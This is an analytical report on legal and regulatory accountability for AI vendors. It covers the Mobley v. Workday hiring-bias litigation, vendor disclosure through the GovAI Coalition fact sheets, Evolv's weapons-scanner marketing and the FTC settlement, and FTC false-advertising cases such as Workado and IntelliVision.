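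In the Northern District of California's *Notice of Questions for Hearing* (2024), Lin had asked both sides to imagine a vendor that secretly builds a tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges and sells it to employers who don't know what it does. Workday's lawyer conceded that an employer would have to know what was happening to be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin concluded that nobody would be liable unless the vendor could be liable as an agent.

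The judge also saw no reason to treat software differently from people. In an older case, an appeals court held a benefits administrator liable for using life-expectancy tables that led to higher payments for men. Under Workday's argument, she wrote, the administrator could have avoided liability by selling the employer a program that did the same calculations.

The job applicants have an easier way to sue the vendor than the people whom Michigan's software flagged for fraud, who had to argue that private contractors had violated the Constitution. But the theory that the vendor is the employer's agent is weak in one respect, because an agent normally works under the control of whoever hired it, and an employer cannot inspect a vendor's secret scoring rules, let alone direct them. In the law review essay *Algorithm as Agent*, Chang (2026) argues that a right to control is enough, even if the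 employer rarely uses it, and that employers have this right because they can switch a feature off, override a score or cancel the contract.

The more Workday stresses that customers control its features, the more it supplies the element that was missing from the theory. But Workday wins if customers control everything, because its software is then only a tool, like a spreadsheet.

Lin dismissed the claim that Workday had discriminated on purpose, because a company can know that its product has a bad effect without intending it. The surviving claims are for "disparate impact", in which a practice that looks neutral harms a protected group more than others. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court that covers California, has not yet reviewed her reasoning. In 1993 it ruled that individual supervisors are not liable as agents, and Workday says that ruling also protects vendors. Lin answered that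 the 1993 court was concerned about employees with limited resources, which does not describe Workday.

### The sales page and the defence

Workday's main defence is that its customers choose which features to switch on and their recruiters choose whom to reject. In 2025 Workday went further and told the court that it "does not recommend, screen out, or otherwise assess or predict" how likely applicants are to succeed.

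In the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), Lin compared that denial with Workday's other statements. Workday's website advertised that it could shorten hiring by "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward" and promised "equitable, AI- and ML-driven job recommendations". In recruiting, to "disposition" an applicant is to settle the outcome of their application, often by rejecting it.

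Workday had also described a feature called Candidate Skills Match when answering the plaintiffs' written questions. It uses AI to extract skills from a job posting and from an application, compares the two, and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Lin wrote that Workday had not explained why this wasn't assessing applicants. She understood Workday to be arguing that the software did not "recommend" because it could not reject anyone without some employer involvement. She replied that software can take part in a decision without making it alone.

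A company that sells screening software wants buyers to believe that the software does most of the screening, because that saves recruiters' time, but in a lawsuit its lawyers want the judge to believe that the software does very little. If Workday's website exaggerated how much its product decides by itself, the company's best defence is to show that the product does less than advertised. Chang suggests that future plaintiffs deliberately use this kind of marketing. For example, a vendor's claim that its product cuts screening time by some percentage could support an allegation that recruiters just approve whatever the software suggests.

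Overclaiming has helped outsiders here. Mobley could not see how any employer had set up Workday's software, and the company's advertising was one of the few sources he had on what the software did.

However, advertising is weak evidence of how a product works. At this early stage, a judge has to assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true. "Automatically dispositioning" could describe a rule the employer wrote, such as rejecting anyone without a nursing licence, and software applying such a rule could also send a rejection at 1:50 in the morning. The line about "job recommendations" is weaker still, since it could mean recommending jobs to people. Vendors can also respond by rewriting their websites without changing the software, which would leave outsiders with less evidence of how it works.

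### From one applicant to 15,000

In May 2025 Lin let Mobley invite other people to join the age-discrimination claim. She did this by provisionally certifying a "collective", a group lawsuit that covers only those who sign up. To belong, a person must:

- have been 40 or over and have applied through Workday since 24 September 2020
- have had an application that Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened, with a result short of a recommendation to hire
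- show that the employer received that result, or that the software rejected the application automatically

Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* rightly described certification at this stage as a low bar. It only lets the court send out notices, and Workday could ask Lin to break up the group once both sides had gathered evidence.

The figure of 1.1 billion applications that people often attach to this ruling is Workday's count of all applications that employers rejected through its platform in the period. Chang describes the collective as aggregating that many, but the count covers applicants of every age, including those who applied to employers that never switched on the AI, and a person who applied 100 times adds 100 to the total. Workday used the figure to argue that the group would be unmanageably large. Lin called it a rough estimate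 that ignored the limits she had set, and said that widespread discrimination, if it had happened, was no reason to keep people from hearing about the case. In December 2025, the court approved a plan for sending the notices, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. More than 15,000 people have joined.

The court also widened the case to include two features from HiredScore, a company Workday bought in 2024. Spotlight rates how well an application fits a job, and Fetch suggests people for open positions. Workday objected that HiredScore was a separate product with different technology, but the court put off that question.

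On June 22, 2026, Lin refused to dismiss claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act, according to *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, a law firm account by Maatman, Brown and Underwood. The plaintiffs had alleged that Workday designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. Workday replied that California law should not apply to job seekers elsewhere. Lin had called that position "odd" at a hearing and suggested that, if accepted, it would expose the company to the laws of all 50 states and of foreign countries, according to *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*, from the legal news service Law360.

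Under a 2023 California Supreme Court decision, Workday is directly responsible for what it does on an employer's behalf, whether or not the employer is liable. This is a big change for the plaintiffs. In 2024, Lin dismissed Mobley's earlier California claim partly because Mobley had not identified any employer that had discriminated against him.

The age claim is legally vulnerable despite the size of the collective. Workday argues that federal age discrimination law lets employees, but not job applicants, sue over unintended effects, and two appeals courts in other parts of the country have ruled that way. Lin disagreed. In July 2026, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, the court refused to let Workday appeal the question to the Ninth Circuit immediately. If the Ninth Circuit eventually sides with Workday, the collective would lose its federal claim without anyone having established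 how the software treated older applicants.

### What the applicants cannot see

To win, the plaintiffs must show that a specific practice caused older, Black, female or disabled applicants to do noticeably worse. For that they need to know, for a large number of applications, what score the software gave, which group the applicant belonged to, and what the employer did next. They asked Workday for its customers' applicant data and for Workday's own tests for bias. Laurel Beeler, a magistrate judge who was handling disputes over evidence, refused both requests on May 29, 2026.

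Whether Workday had to hand over the applicant data depended on its customer contracts. In an American lawsuit, a party has to hand over only what is in its "possession, custody, or control". Workday stores the applications, but its standard contract, which CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) quotes, gives the customer "all right, title and interest" in them. A disclosure clause lets Workday release the data if the law requires it, but the customer may go to court to stop it. Beeler therefore held that Workday had no right to get the data on demand. A year earlier, Lin had expected the disclosure clause to let Workday reach the data it needed to notify the collective, so plaintiffs who can use the clause to find members may still be unable to use it to prove their case.

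The plaintiffs had also subpoenaed employers. Some replied that the plaintiffs should ask Workday, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. Beeler encouraged everyone to work it out.

The bias tests stayed secret because of attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications between a client and its lawyers. Workday's lawyers chose the data, directed the testing and used the results to give legal advice, and only people who needed the results for that purpose could see them. The plaintiffs argued that Workday could not advertise its bias testing in a published "AI Fact Sheet" and then hide the tests. Beeler ruled that Workday had not given up the privilege by merely mentioning the tests outside the lawsuit.

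The judge ordered Workday to hand over its EEO-1 reports and its records for the federal office that oversees hiring by government contractors. Large employers use EEO-1 reports to tell the government how many staff they have by job type, sex and race. Workday uses its own tools to hire, so these documents could show what it knew about disparities.

| Evidence | Who has it | What the plaintiffs can get |
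|---|---|---|
| Scores and outcomes for each application | Workday stores them, and its customers own them | Whatever they can obtain from employers by subpoena |
| Applicants' ages | Employers, if they collected them | Graduation years as a rough substitute |
| Which customers switched the AI on | Workday | Names of customers that used the HiredScore features |
| Workday's bias tests | Workday and its lawyers | Nothing |
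| Make-up of Workday's own workforce | Workday | The federal filings, for one employer out of thousands |

### Is the privilege justified?

There is a good case for the privilege. The Supreme Court has long held that it protects what clients and lawyers tell each other but not the underlying facts, and the plaintiffs argued that test data are facts. Favro explains in *AI Governance* that Beeler disagreed because the lawyers had selected these particular data to advise their client, so handing them over could show how the lawyers were thinking about the case. Companies would also have a reason to run fewer tests if an opponent could obtain every internal test, and applicants would be worse off with software that nobody had checked. Cathy O'Neil's experience with clients who fear what an audit might find suggests that this worry is realistic.

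Favro contrasts the ruling with two cases in which courts refused to protect AI-related documents because lawyers had played little or no part in creating them. The privilege probably wouldn't cover tests that engineers ran to improve the product either. Because a party generally can't rely on test results in court while refusing to show them to the other side, Workday can't easily use its tests to defend itself, even if they went well.

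Normally, privilege keeps only the lawyers' analysis from the other side, which can collect the same facts and do its own. Here the plaintiffs can't easily do that, because the raw data belong to hundreds of employers. Each half of Beeler's ruling is reasonable, but together they let Workday say it tests for bias while nobody outside can learn whether the software passed or repeat the test. The law firm HH Law thought the opinion was well reasoned, but wrote that "the black box stayed closed, or at least partially closed".

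The effect may spread well beyond Workday. Maatman and his colleagues advise companies that use AI in hiring to have lawyers direct their bias testing. Companies that follow this advice may test more, but their results will be much harder for applicants, regulators and buyers to obtain. New York's law at least requires employers to publish an audit summary.

### Workday's motions of November 2026

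On September 14, 2026, the plaintiffs asked Lin to let them represent nationwide classes of applicants in claims about race, sex, age and disability. They allege that Workday trains its AI on data about employers' existing staff and so reproduces old biases, which Workday denies. On November 10, Workday asked her to refuse and to break up the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes both filings.

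Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions" the plaintiffs challenge. It says that for the overwhelming majority of the 15,000 people in the collective, there is no evidence that its AI ever scored them. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age, because the data they had obtained did not include it, and declined to give an opinion on what caused the rejections. Workday also argues that no single trial could settle everyone's claim, because the three features came from two companies, learned from different data and work differently for each customer.

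Workday told the court in 2025 that it can see which customers have switched on AI features and, if a customer agrees, look up the score an applicant received. Most of the evidence the plaintiffs lack is therefore stored on Workday's servers, which makes the complaint about missing scores less persuasive.

In their statements to the court, the plaintiffs described the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on one of the AI features and from nearly 500 that had not. Workday's best argument is that if applicants fail just as often where the AI is off, their failures are not evidence against it. This argument undercuts the case's original inference from Mobley's hundred rejections.

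The comparison does not rule out bias in the software, because most applications fail everywhere. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature cut the share of applicants over 40 who got an interview from 8% to 6%. That would be a serious disparity, but more than nine in ten of these applicants would report rejection or silence with or without the feature. Detecting the disparity would require each group's interview rates with the feature on and off, and calculating those takes the employers' data.

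The government is unlikely to collect the data for them. The EEOC filed a brief supporting Mobley in 2024, but according to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), the agency had never sued an employer over AI itself, even before an April 2025 executive order made disparate-impact cases a low priority for federal agencies.

Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. If she breaks up the collective, its more than 15,000 members will have to pursue their claims individually, each needing proof the group has not yet obtained.

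## Vendor fact sheets and Evolv's weapons scanners in public purchasing

Derek Mobley could not ask Workday for its test results before he applied for a job. A city or school district should be in a better position, because it can ask questions before it pays and the seller wants the contract, but public buyers often learn little beyond the sales pitch until the product is installed.

### How a public body buys AI

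Rules differ from place to place, but a typical purchase goes like this:

1. Staff look at what is on the market, through sales pages, demonstrations and talks with vendors.
2. The agency writes down its requirements and invites offers.
3. Staff compare the offers, which consist mostly of the vendors' own answers.
4. The agency signs a contract, often for several years.
5. The vendor installs the system, and the agency sees how it does on its own cases.

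Unless the agency insists on a trial before it signs, it depends on the seller's word for the first four steps, and even after the fifth it may know little about the system. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which researchers sent open-records requests to 42 US agencies. The agencies consistently lacked basic facts about the systems they were using, such as the training data and the inputs. Agencies also rely on security and management certificates, but no comparable certificate covers whether a model is biased or suits the job.

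The GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local governments that formed in 2023 and now has over 600 public bodies as members, tried to fix this with a standard questionnaire called the AI FactSheet. It has 23 open-ended questions for vendors about what a system is for, what data trained it, how well it performs and who oversees it. Some agencies use the sheet in early conversations, while others make it a formal requirement. The coalition publishes completed sheets in a searchable registry. Its reviewers mainly check that vendors have answered every question, and leave each government to judge the quality of the answers.

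### What vendors wrote on the fact sheets

Kuehnert and colleagues interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies, and analyzed 39 sheets that vendors had completed by October 2025. Two researchers scored each sheet on a three-point rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, where 1 means little or no relevant information and 3 means a substantive answer. The scores measure how much a vendor disclosed, so a good product with an uninformative sheet would score low.

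Vendors did best at explaining what their products were for, with 16 of the 39 fact sheets getting top marks. On training data, 22 sheets got the lowest score. Performance results were missing from 21 sheets, although 18 of those mentioned a measure such as accuracy. None of the reported results came from a public dataset, so buyers could not repeat the tests or run them on rival products.

One vendor reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". A buyer can't tell from this what questions the vendor asked, how hard they were, or who decided which answers were right. Another vendor wrote that its training data were "collected with proprietary methods". Asked about conditions in which its system performs poorly, a third answered that outcomes "totally depend on the use case", which could be said of most AI systems.

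Other answers read like marketing. Vendors promised to "revolutionize government operations" and to provide "always-available, tireless, and patient support". One answered the question about performance with a "70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time". A buyer would also want to know how many of the faster reports contain mistakes.

### Why vendors say so little

Vendors gave the researchers three main reasons for how they filled in the fact sheets. The first was competition, since what a company writes to a government can become public under freedom-of-information law. One vendor worried that it "could get right into your competitor's hands", and another called its methods "our edge". Second, some vendors build on a model from a larger company, such as OpenAI, and don't know what data trained it. Third, several saw the sheet as marketing, including one that wanted to "maximize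 the eyeballs" on its product.

Some buyers encourage this. A city finance specialist told the researchers, "I don't care about the programming", and wanted to know how the product solves the problem.

Vendors can reasonably keep their methods secret from competitors, but that doesn't justify withholding test results, since an error rate doesn't reveal how a product works. A vendor that relies on a larger company's model may not know the training data, but it can still test its own finished product. The results are more likely missing because a vendor that publishes an honest error rate will look worse than a rival that claims "high accuracy", and nobody in the purchasing process checks the rival's claim.

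Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that the sheets cannot support a serious technical assessment, and they advise the coalition not to certify quality based on the sheets alone. They still think the sheets can help start a dialogue. For example, if a vendor claims to manage bias through "a mandatory human review process", the agency can ask what the reviewers do. One city's privacy specialist said that a vendor had answered openly, if imperfectly, because it knew the questioning "wasn't a 'gotcha'". The researchers suggest adding independent audits, trial runs and a way for governments to tell each other how past purchases turned out.

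This is sensible, but a dialogue helps only if the buyer knows what to ask, and both vendors and agencies told the researchers that agencies may lack the expertise. A completed sheet can also reassure people who should be worried. The vendors in the sample had joined a voluntary transparency effort, so those outside it may well disclose less. The researchers worked closely with the coalition's leaders, which gave them unusual access and perhaps a reason to judge the sheets leniently.

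### What Evolv told its customers

Evolv, a Massachusetts company, sells a walk-through weapons scanner called Evolv Express. According to the *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (FTC, 2024), it uses low-frequency electromagnetic fields to detect the size, shape and composition of objects people are carrying. Software then decides whether an object looks like a weapon.

Any weapons scanner has to trade missed weapons against false alarms. A higher sensitivity setting catches more knives but also stops more laptops. Guards using ordinary metal detectors reduce the problem by having people empty their pockets, which is slow. Evolv advertised that visitors could keep walking with their coats and bags on and, according to the FTC, that customers could cut labor costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. In effect, Evolv was claiming to have avoided most of the trade-off.

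Evolv promised "Weapons-Free Zones" on its home page, and Peter George, then its chief executive, said it had signatures for "all the guns, all the bombs and all the large tactical knives", as quoted in BBC News' *Manchester Arena's weapon scanning tech questioned*. By late 2024 its scanners were in more than 800 schools across 40 states, and schools made up half of Evolv's business.

### Two versions of one test

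In October 2021 the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security (NCS4) at the University of Southern Mississippi tested Evolv's scanner in Columbus, Ohio. It published a report in March 2022 that gave Evolv 2.84 out of 3. Evolv also had a private version of the report, which IPVM, a research firm that covers security equipment, obtained along with related emails through a freedom-of-information request. IPVM and the BBC reported on these documents in late 2022.

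| | Public version | Private version |
|---|---|---|
| Finding weapons | One average of 2.7 for eight tests | A score for each test, including 1.3 for knives |
| Large knives | No separate result | Missed 42% of the time in 24 walk-throughs |
| Very small pistols | No separate result | Detected 92% of the time |
| Evaluators' advice | Left out | Be fully transparent with potential customers |

An average is a good place to lose a bad result. If 2.7 is a plain average of eight scores and one of them was 1.3, the other seven averaged 2.9:

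(8 × 2.7 − 1.3) ÷ 7 = 2.9

The knife results carried even less weight in the overall score of 2.84, because that score also covered features such as an icon that turns red when a tablet loses its connection. According to IPVM, that icon counted as much as the ability to find knives.

Emails and drafts in IPVM's *NCS4's Secretly Paid-For, Manipulated Research Results* show that Evolv drafted the criteria for the test whose result it called "third party validation" from a "trusted, fully independent third party". A draft contract names Evolv as the sponsor, and two people familiar with the costs put the price at about $20,000. The report went through at least 14 drafts, and in one of them an Evolv employee deleted the conclusion that "knives were not consistently detected". An evaluator's comment that the scanner could not detect metals without iron, such as aluminum and lead, was also removed.

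NCS4 answered that Evolv had only given feedback through tracked changes, that it had kept control of the original itself, and that the evaluators had approved every change to their comments. It added that its reports are "not research output or a validation of capabilities". So by the testers' account, Evolv was wrong to advertise the report as validation.

Evolv did not dispute the private findings. It said that a public list of weaknesses would be a blueprint for getting weapons past the guards, and that prospective customers could read the private version if they signed a confidentiality agreement. This argument has some merit, since a school gains nothing if its students learn which knives get through. But Evolv could have kept the details secret without telling the public that its scanners detected everything. Buyers also had to know or suspect that the private version existed before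 they could ask about it.

Evolv also made a questionable claim to the BBC that a British government body had tested its scanners. The Home Office would neither confirm nor deny this. The company later changed the claim to "better reflect the process taken", according to Silicon UK's *AI Security Company Backtracks On UK Testing Claims*.

### The stabbing in Utica

In March 2022, the school board in Utica, New York, bought $3.7 million worth of Evolv scanners for 13 schools. NCS4 had sent Evolv a draft of its results in December 2021, so the company knew about the knife results at least two months before the sale. It is unclear whether Evolv told Utica.

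On 31 October 2022 a student at Utica's Proctor High School stabbed an 18-year-old schoolmate in the head, neck, back and hand. The BBC article *AI scanner used in hundreds of US schools misses knives* cites a source who had seen the security footage and said the attacker walked in past the scanners with the knife. The knife was more than nine inches long according to the BBC and seven according to the FTC. Superintendent Brian Nolan said the district's investigation had found that the system "was not designed to detect knives".

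According to the FTC, school officials then raised the sensitivity, and half of the alarms or scans were false (the agency's summary is unclear on which). If half of all scans were false, a school of 1,000 students would have to search about 500 innocent people every morning. The district replaced the scanners at Proctor with ten metal detectors but kept them in its other 12 schools because it could not afford to replace them all. Staff at those 12 schools later found three more knives on students, each time because somebody had reported them. The students said they had walked through the scanners with the knives.

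Evolv changed "Weapons-Free Zones" on its home page to "Safe Zones" and later to "Safer Zones". When the BBC asked what it had told schools, Evolv did not answer and pointed to a blog post in which George wrote that public marketing was deliberately unspecific and that the company told security professionals about the system's limits privately. WCNC, a local television station, reported that neither Evolv nor the school district in Charlotte, North Carolina, would say when the company had told the district about the NCS4 findings.

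### Thirty days in the subway

New York's mayor, Eric Adams, announced in March 2024 that the city would try the scanners in the subway. According to amNewYork, Evolv's chief executive had told investors a few weeks earlier that subways were not a "good use case".

The trial ran for 30 days that summer at 20 stations. Adams had promised to publish the results, but the police released them in October, about two months after the trial ended and after repeated requests from City & State (*The results are in! Evolv gun scanners recover zero guns in subways*, 2024). In a four-sentence statement, the police reported 2,749 scans, 118 false positives, 12 knives and no guns.

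ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns* gives the false positive rate as 4.29%, or 118 out of 2,749 scans. If the scanner found all 12 knives, it raised 130 alarms, and 91% of them were false. Both figures are correct, but a salesman would quote the first and a critic the second. The 85% false positive rate for guns that amNewYork reports from an earlier trial at a city hospital may also be a share of alarms rather than of scans. The police did not say whether the knives were illegal or were pocket knives that riders may carry.

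The Legal Aid Society, which represents poor New Yorkers, called the trial "objectively a failure" because it found no guns. That does not follow. Suppose, to invent a number, that one rider in 5,000 carries a gun. Then even a perfect scanner would have a 58% chance of finding none in 2,749 scans:

(1 − 1/5,000)^2,749 ≈ 0.58

Evolv said the scanners had worked as a deterrent, according to FOX 5 NY's *Here's how many weapons the NYC subway scanner pilot program found*. But finding no guns doesn't show deterrence, because scanners that missed every gun would also find none.

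The trial was also tiny. The police scanned about 92 people a day across all the stations, while Evolv has said one scanner can handle up to 3,600 people an hour. The statement left out how many officers the scanners needed, how long each scan took and how many riders refused, all of which a city would need to know to run them at hundreds of entrances. When the results came out, the city had not paid for the trial or signed a contract.

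### The FTC's complaint and the right to cancel

In November 2024 the FTC sued Evolv for deceptive marketing and settled with it the same day. According to Ferguson's summary of the complaint, the FTC alleged that the scanner failed to reliably detect guns and knives at average settings, and that false positives rose to as much as 50% at higher settings. In a second charge, the FTC alleged that Evolv had called the testers behind the NCS4 report independent without disclosing that it had helped design the test, worked to remove negative findings and sponsored the center's luncheons.

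According to the complaint, Evolv introduced a more sensitive setting in 2023 to catch more knives. It warned customers that the scanners would still miss some, that false alarms would rise and that they might need more staff. It also advised schools to add conveyor belts for harmless items. With these changes, the scanners worked more like the cheaper metal detectors they were supposed to replace.

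The court order, attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), bars Evolv from making claims about detection, false alarms, labor costs or test results without reliable evidence. It includes no fine, and Evolv neither admitted nor denied the allegations. Evolv also had to let some school customers cancel the rest of their contracts within 60 days of a notice. To qualify, a school had to have signed between April 2022 and June 2023. The order excluded schools that had:

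- run a trial of at least 30 days before buying
- bought 15 or more scanners
- added more scanners over 45 days after they first started using them

Utica's board bought its scanners in March 2022, so the district in the FTC's best-known example probably could not cancel.

The commissioners disagreed over even this modest remedy. In 2021 the Supreme Court had ruled that the FTC could use this part of its statute only to stop ongoing or future violations, not to recover customers' money. In her 2024 *Concurring and Dissenting Statement*, Commissioner Melissa Holyoak argued that the school contracts contained no right to cancel, so the FTC was rewriting them and effectively giving schools a refund. Ferguson thought that holding schools to contracts obtained through misrepresentation was itself a continuing violation, which a court could forbid, though he admitted that the agency was "on the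 very edge of its authority". Both supported the complaint. Under either view, schools could not recover what they had already paid.

In a statement carried by SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry* (2024), Evolv welcomed the settlement, saying that the inquiry was about past marketing and that the FTC had not disputed that its scanners basically work. The claim about the scanners is hard to reconcile with an allegation that they did not reliably detect guns and knives at average settings. The FTC did, however, ban claims and leave the product on sale.

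Evolv also said the cancellable contracts covered about 4% of its scanners. Evolv (2025) later reported that 60 of the 65 eligible customers had kept their contracts, and presented this as a sign of trust. Trust was probably part of the reason. But schools kept their contracts by default, and those that cancelled had to find and pay for a replacement, which Utica had found it could not afford.

Buyers generally did not seem very concerned. Baltimore's schools signed a four-year, $5.46 million deal with Evolv while the FTC was still investigating the company, Government Technology reported. Evolv added 70 customers in the second quarter of 2026, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv Expands Weapons Detection Footprint as Customers Embrace Broader Security Platform* (2026).

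### What a trial shows that documents don't

Satisfied customers are worth listening to because some know more about the scanners than the critics do. Cera and Koppelman interviewed several in *Schools Stick With Evolv After FTC Action*. A fund affiliated with their publisher held Evolv shares and stood to gain from good news. The head of security for schools in Niagara Falls liked that the scanner shows guards where on the body an object is, while a metal detector only beeps. The scanners do find guns. In November 2026, one detected a firearm that a student had at a Texas high school, according to KLIF's *Gun Found At McKinney High* (2026).

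Cera and Koppelman also published records from Dorchester County, Maryland, where the scanners raised 33,515 alerts in 145,460 scans over seven months. Only 123 of the alerts were for real weapons. Nearly one scan in four raised an alert, and about one alert in 270 was justified. Administrators still defended the scanners, and a school may reasonably accept that many searches to find 123 weapons. But it ought to know the number before it signs a contract, and Dorchester could learn it only by using the scanners on its own students, with their own laptops and binders. The NCS4 test had not included laptops. An Evolv executive had also changed a line in the draft to say that such items "may" cause false alerts, where the testers had written "will".

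| What a buyer needs to know | From documents | From an ordinary trial | From walking known weapons through |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often it stops harmless people | Only that large items may cause false alerts | Yes | No |
| Which weapons it misses | Only in the private version of the test report | No | Yes |
| How many staff it needs | An advertised saving of 70% | Yes | No |

An ordinary trial cannot measure missed weapons because nobody searches the people the scanner clears. The subway trial had this gap, and so do the more favorable statistics. In Prince William County, Virginia, the number of knives and other non-firearm weapons found fell by 72% in the scanners' first year. Students may have stopped bringing them, but part of the drop could also be because staff trusted the scanners and stopped looking.

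The settlement's exclusion of schools that had run a 30-day trial is therefore only partly justified. Such a school would have known about the false alarms when it signed, so it could hardly claim it was misled about them. But it could easily have gone 30 days without learning that the scanner misses large knives.

A school can test the scanners itself in a day or so, with no help from the vendor beyond a scanner. The safety director of the Madera school district in California says he had police officers walk through with "every weapon imaginable" before relying on the scanners. He found that some small knives got through on the lighter settings, and he kept the product. Such a test is not worth much unless it uses the sensitivity setting that the school will use on a normal morning, because a scanner can detect weapons on one setting and avoid false alarms from laptops only on another.

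Schools can also end up testing products for vendors. According to TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026), Hempfield Area High School agreed to help train Wi-AI, a different company's weapons detector, but switched it off in November 2026 after it kept mistaking everyday items for guns.

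## US false-advertising cases against AI vendors

The FTC stopped Evolv from making certain claims about its weapons scanners but left the scanners on sale. False-advertising cases against AI vendors often end that way, because this area of law mainly governs what sellers tell customers and only indirectly how well the product works.

### What a seller needs before it advertises

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair and deceptive business practices. Broadly, a seller deceives customers if it misleads reasonable people about something that affects their decision to buy. A seller must also have competent evidence for a performance claim before publishing it. In *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), the FTC alleges that an accuracy claim was false or misleading, or that the company could not substantiate it at the time, either of which would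 break the law.

A company that advertises 98% accuracy without evidence is breaking the law until it has that evidence, even if its first test a year later shows the claim was true all along. The evidence also has to fit the claim, so a good score on academic papers doesn't support a promise of accuracy on marketing copy.

Under this rule, the FTC can win without testing the product, by showing that the seller had no proper tests. A case can therefore end without anyone finding out how often the product fails.

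Business customers get the same protection as consumers. Many of the recent cases involve claims made to other businesses, according to *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*, a review by Fleischaker (2026) for the law firm Holland & Knight. This matters for software that hospitals, employers and public agencies buy.

### Operation AI Comply

In September 2024 the FTC announced five cases under the name Operation AI Comply. DoNotPay sold a "robot lawyer" that it had never tested against a human lawyer, the agency alleged. Rytr sold a writing tool that could produce customer reviews. The other three companies promised people an income from online stores, with AI doing much of the work.

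By one law firm's count, seven of the FTC's first twelve AI cases concerned business opportunities or coaching. That share depends on what counts as an AI case, but it is roughly the same among the better-known cases since 2023.

| Type of claim | Companies | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings promises | Automators AI, Ascend Ecom, Ecommerce Empire Builders, FBA Machine, Click Profit, Air AI | 6 |
| Accuracy or performance | DoNotPay, Evolv, IntelliVision, accessiBe, Workado | 5 |
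| Other | Rytr (fake reviews), Cox Media Group and two partners (a service that did not exist as described) | 2 |

The full total is larger, since Fleischaker puts the number of new AI-washing cases in 2025 alone at more than a dozen.

The earnings cases involve the most money. According to *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026), the FTC alleged that FBA Machine defrauded its customers of more than $15 million. The proposed settlement included a $15.7 million judgment, partly suspended because the defendants could not pay all of it.

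An observer learns very little about AI from these cases. The stores didn't make the promised money, and the result would have been the same if the "AI-powered software" had been a spreadsheet. Customers notice this kind of failure without help because they can see that their store isn't earning anything, whereas the buyer of a face-recognition system can use it for years without learning its error rate. The FTC also finds it easier to recover money when a seller breaks one of its specific rules, such as those on telemarketing and business opportunities, than when a seller exaggerates a product's accuracy.

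### Workado and the 53% figure

Workado, an Arizona company, claimed that its detector could recognize text from ChatGPT, Claude and other AI programs with more than 98% accuracy. In October 2023 its website said the tool was trained on blogs, Wikipedia, essays and more. In a complaint quoted in *2025 Deceptive Ad Trends*, by the watchdog group Truth in Advertising, the FTC alleged that the model was trained on abstracts of scholarly articles. Workado had not built or trained the model, or tested it on the marketing text its customers usually submitted.

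Workado took the model for its AI detector from Hugging Face, a public repository of AI models, according to CyberScoop's *Workado settles with FTC over allegations it inflated its AI detectors' capabilities*. Workado claimed the detector caught 98% of AI text, but it also offered a pro version that it said could turn AI text into "undetectable AI content".

The FTC called the 53% figure an accuracy rate from "independent testing", and one of its officials compared Workado's detector to a coin toss. But the passage of the complaint that CyberScoop quotes describes 53.2% as the share of AI-written, non-academic texts that the model correctly identified. The model's developers ran the tests, so the testing was independent only of Workado.

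A hit rate of 53% leaves out how often the detector accuses human writers. If it never did, it would be much better than a coin toss. On a sample that is half AI text and half human text, the overall accuracy could be anywhere between these two figures:

- (53.2% + 0%) ÷ 2 ≈ 27%, if it flagged every human writer
- (53.2% + 100%) ÷ 2 ≈ 77%, if it flagged none

Workado's claim of 98% accuracy was therefore wrong on any reading unless AI had written at most about 4% of the texts, even if the detector, which caught 53% of AI texts, never flagged human writing. A student or freelancer accused of using a chatbot would care most about how often the detector mistakes human writing for AI, which the 53% figure doesn't measure.

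The FTC made its order against Workado final in August 2025. The order runs for 20 years, with some exceptions. Workado may not make claims about how well its detectors work unless it has competent evidence. It must keep that evidence and post a description of it on the product's web page within a day of making a claim. The order does not require a payment.

Workado did not admit wrongdoing, but it had to send customers a letter drafted by the FTC, which includes the sentence "The FTC says we didn't have proof to back up those claims." Writers whose work the tool misjudged were not sent the letter because they were never Workado's customers.

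### IntelliVision and zero bias

IntelliVision, a San Jose company, sells face-recognition software for home security systems and smart-home panels. It advertised that the software had one of the highest accuracy rates on the market and "zero gender or racial bias", had been trained on millions of faces, and protected against attempts to fool it with a photo or video. In December 2024 the FTC alleged that the company lacked adequate evidence for these claims, and that it had trained the software on images of only about 100,000 people and then used technology to make variants of those images. Such variants may help software recognize a person in bad light, but they don't add new people to the training data.

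Better evidence was already public from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory that tests face-recognition software submitted by companies. Biometric Update's *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC* reports that NIST's results showed matching rates that varied between demographic groups. The version IntelliVision submitted in December 2023 ranked outside the top 100 for avoiding missed matches. An earlier algorithm ranked higher on a different task, at 74th and 95th in two categories, but most buyers would expect "one of the highest accuracy rates" to mean a better rank than 74th.

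According to Biometric Update, the discrepancies date from late 2018, about six years before the FTC acted. The public test alone did not correct the advertising, probably because people choosing a panel for their front door don't read NIST's tables.

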